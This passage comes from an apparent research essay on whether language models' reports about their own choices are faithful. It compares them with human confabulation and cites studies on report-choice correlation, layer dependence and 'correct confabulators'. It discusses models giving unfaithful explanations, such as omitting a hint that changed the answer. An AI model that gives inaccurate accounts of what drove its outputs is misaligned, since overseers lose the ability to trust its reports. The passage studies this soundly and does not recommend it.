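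A further problem is that training might produce choices and matching reports separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, compare this to someone who correctly guesses that she is using a common mental shortcut because she has read a book about them, not because she noticed herself using it. Tests with hints have the same problem, since a model may mention a hint simply because it is in the question. So an explanation is incomplete if it omits a hint that changed the answer, but mentioning the hint does not prove that the explanation is faithful.

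Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the connection between choices and reports inside the network. They gave the open model Qwen3-32B similar training but never trained it to report on its choices. At an early stage, its choices already followed the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later, its choices had improved slightly, to 0.92, and its reports much more, to 0.83. Inaccurate reports at one stage of training are therefore poor evidence that a system could never report accurately.

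Atkinson and colleagues then taught new characters to both versions. In the accurate version, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate version, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. The researchers suspect that a preference must be early enough in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. In support of this, a smaller model that had failed to report its weights did much better when the researchers trained only its early layers.

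These results make it less likely that the models' reports are produced without drawing on their preferences, at least in this task. But the measure of overlap between choosing and reporting distinguishes only groups of models, not individual ones, and some accurate models had little overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator". Hirstein's patient who says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday would be a human example.

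### Where the parallel breaks down

Models learn to explain themselves from text that people wrote. If people rarely mention position or social pressure when they explain a choice, models will rarely mention them either, whatever happens inside the models. When participants and observers make the same mistake, that is some evidence that they use the same method, but a model may make the mistake only because it learned it from people. Unfaithful explanations by AI systems are therefore not independent evidence that Gazzaniga's interpreter, or anything like it, produces unfaithful explanations in humans.

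Researchers can also record a model's internal activity, change one part of it, and run the same moment again, which they cannot do with a person. In the human studies, researchers had no measure of the essay writers' beliefs about tuition fees apart from what the writers said and did. The magnet in the finger-lifting experiment was much less precise than Lindsey's injections. But researchers still only partly understand the patterns they record and change in models, which limits this advantage.

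Finally, people who confabulate believe what they say. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or any other attitudes. If models have none, the explanation about carrying the 1 is unfaithful but not a confabulation, and a model that doesn't mention a hint is not concealing it in the way a person would.

The study of Macbeth's flat does not settle this, because the models always chose on behalf of a character, and an actor can tell you what Macbeth wants without telling you what she wants. Still, the weights determined which flat the models picked, so a correct report of the weights is a correct report of what drove the choices, even if neither the models nor the characters wanted what the weights favoured, such as a low ceiling.
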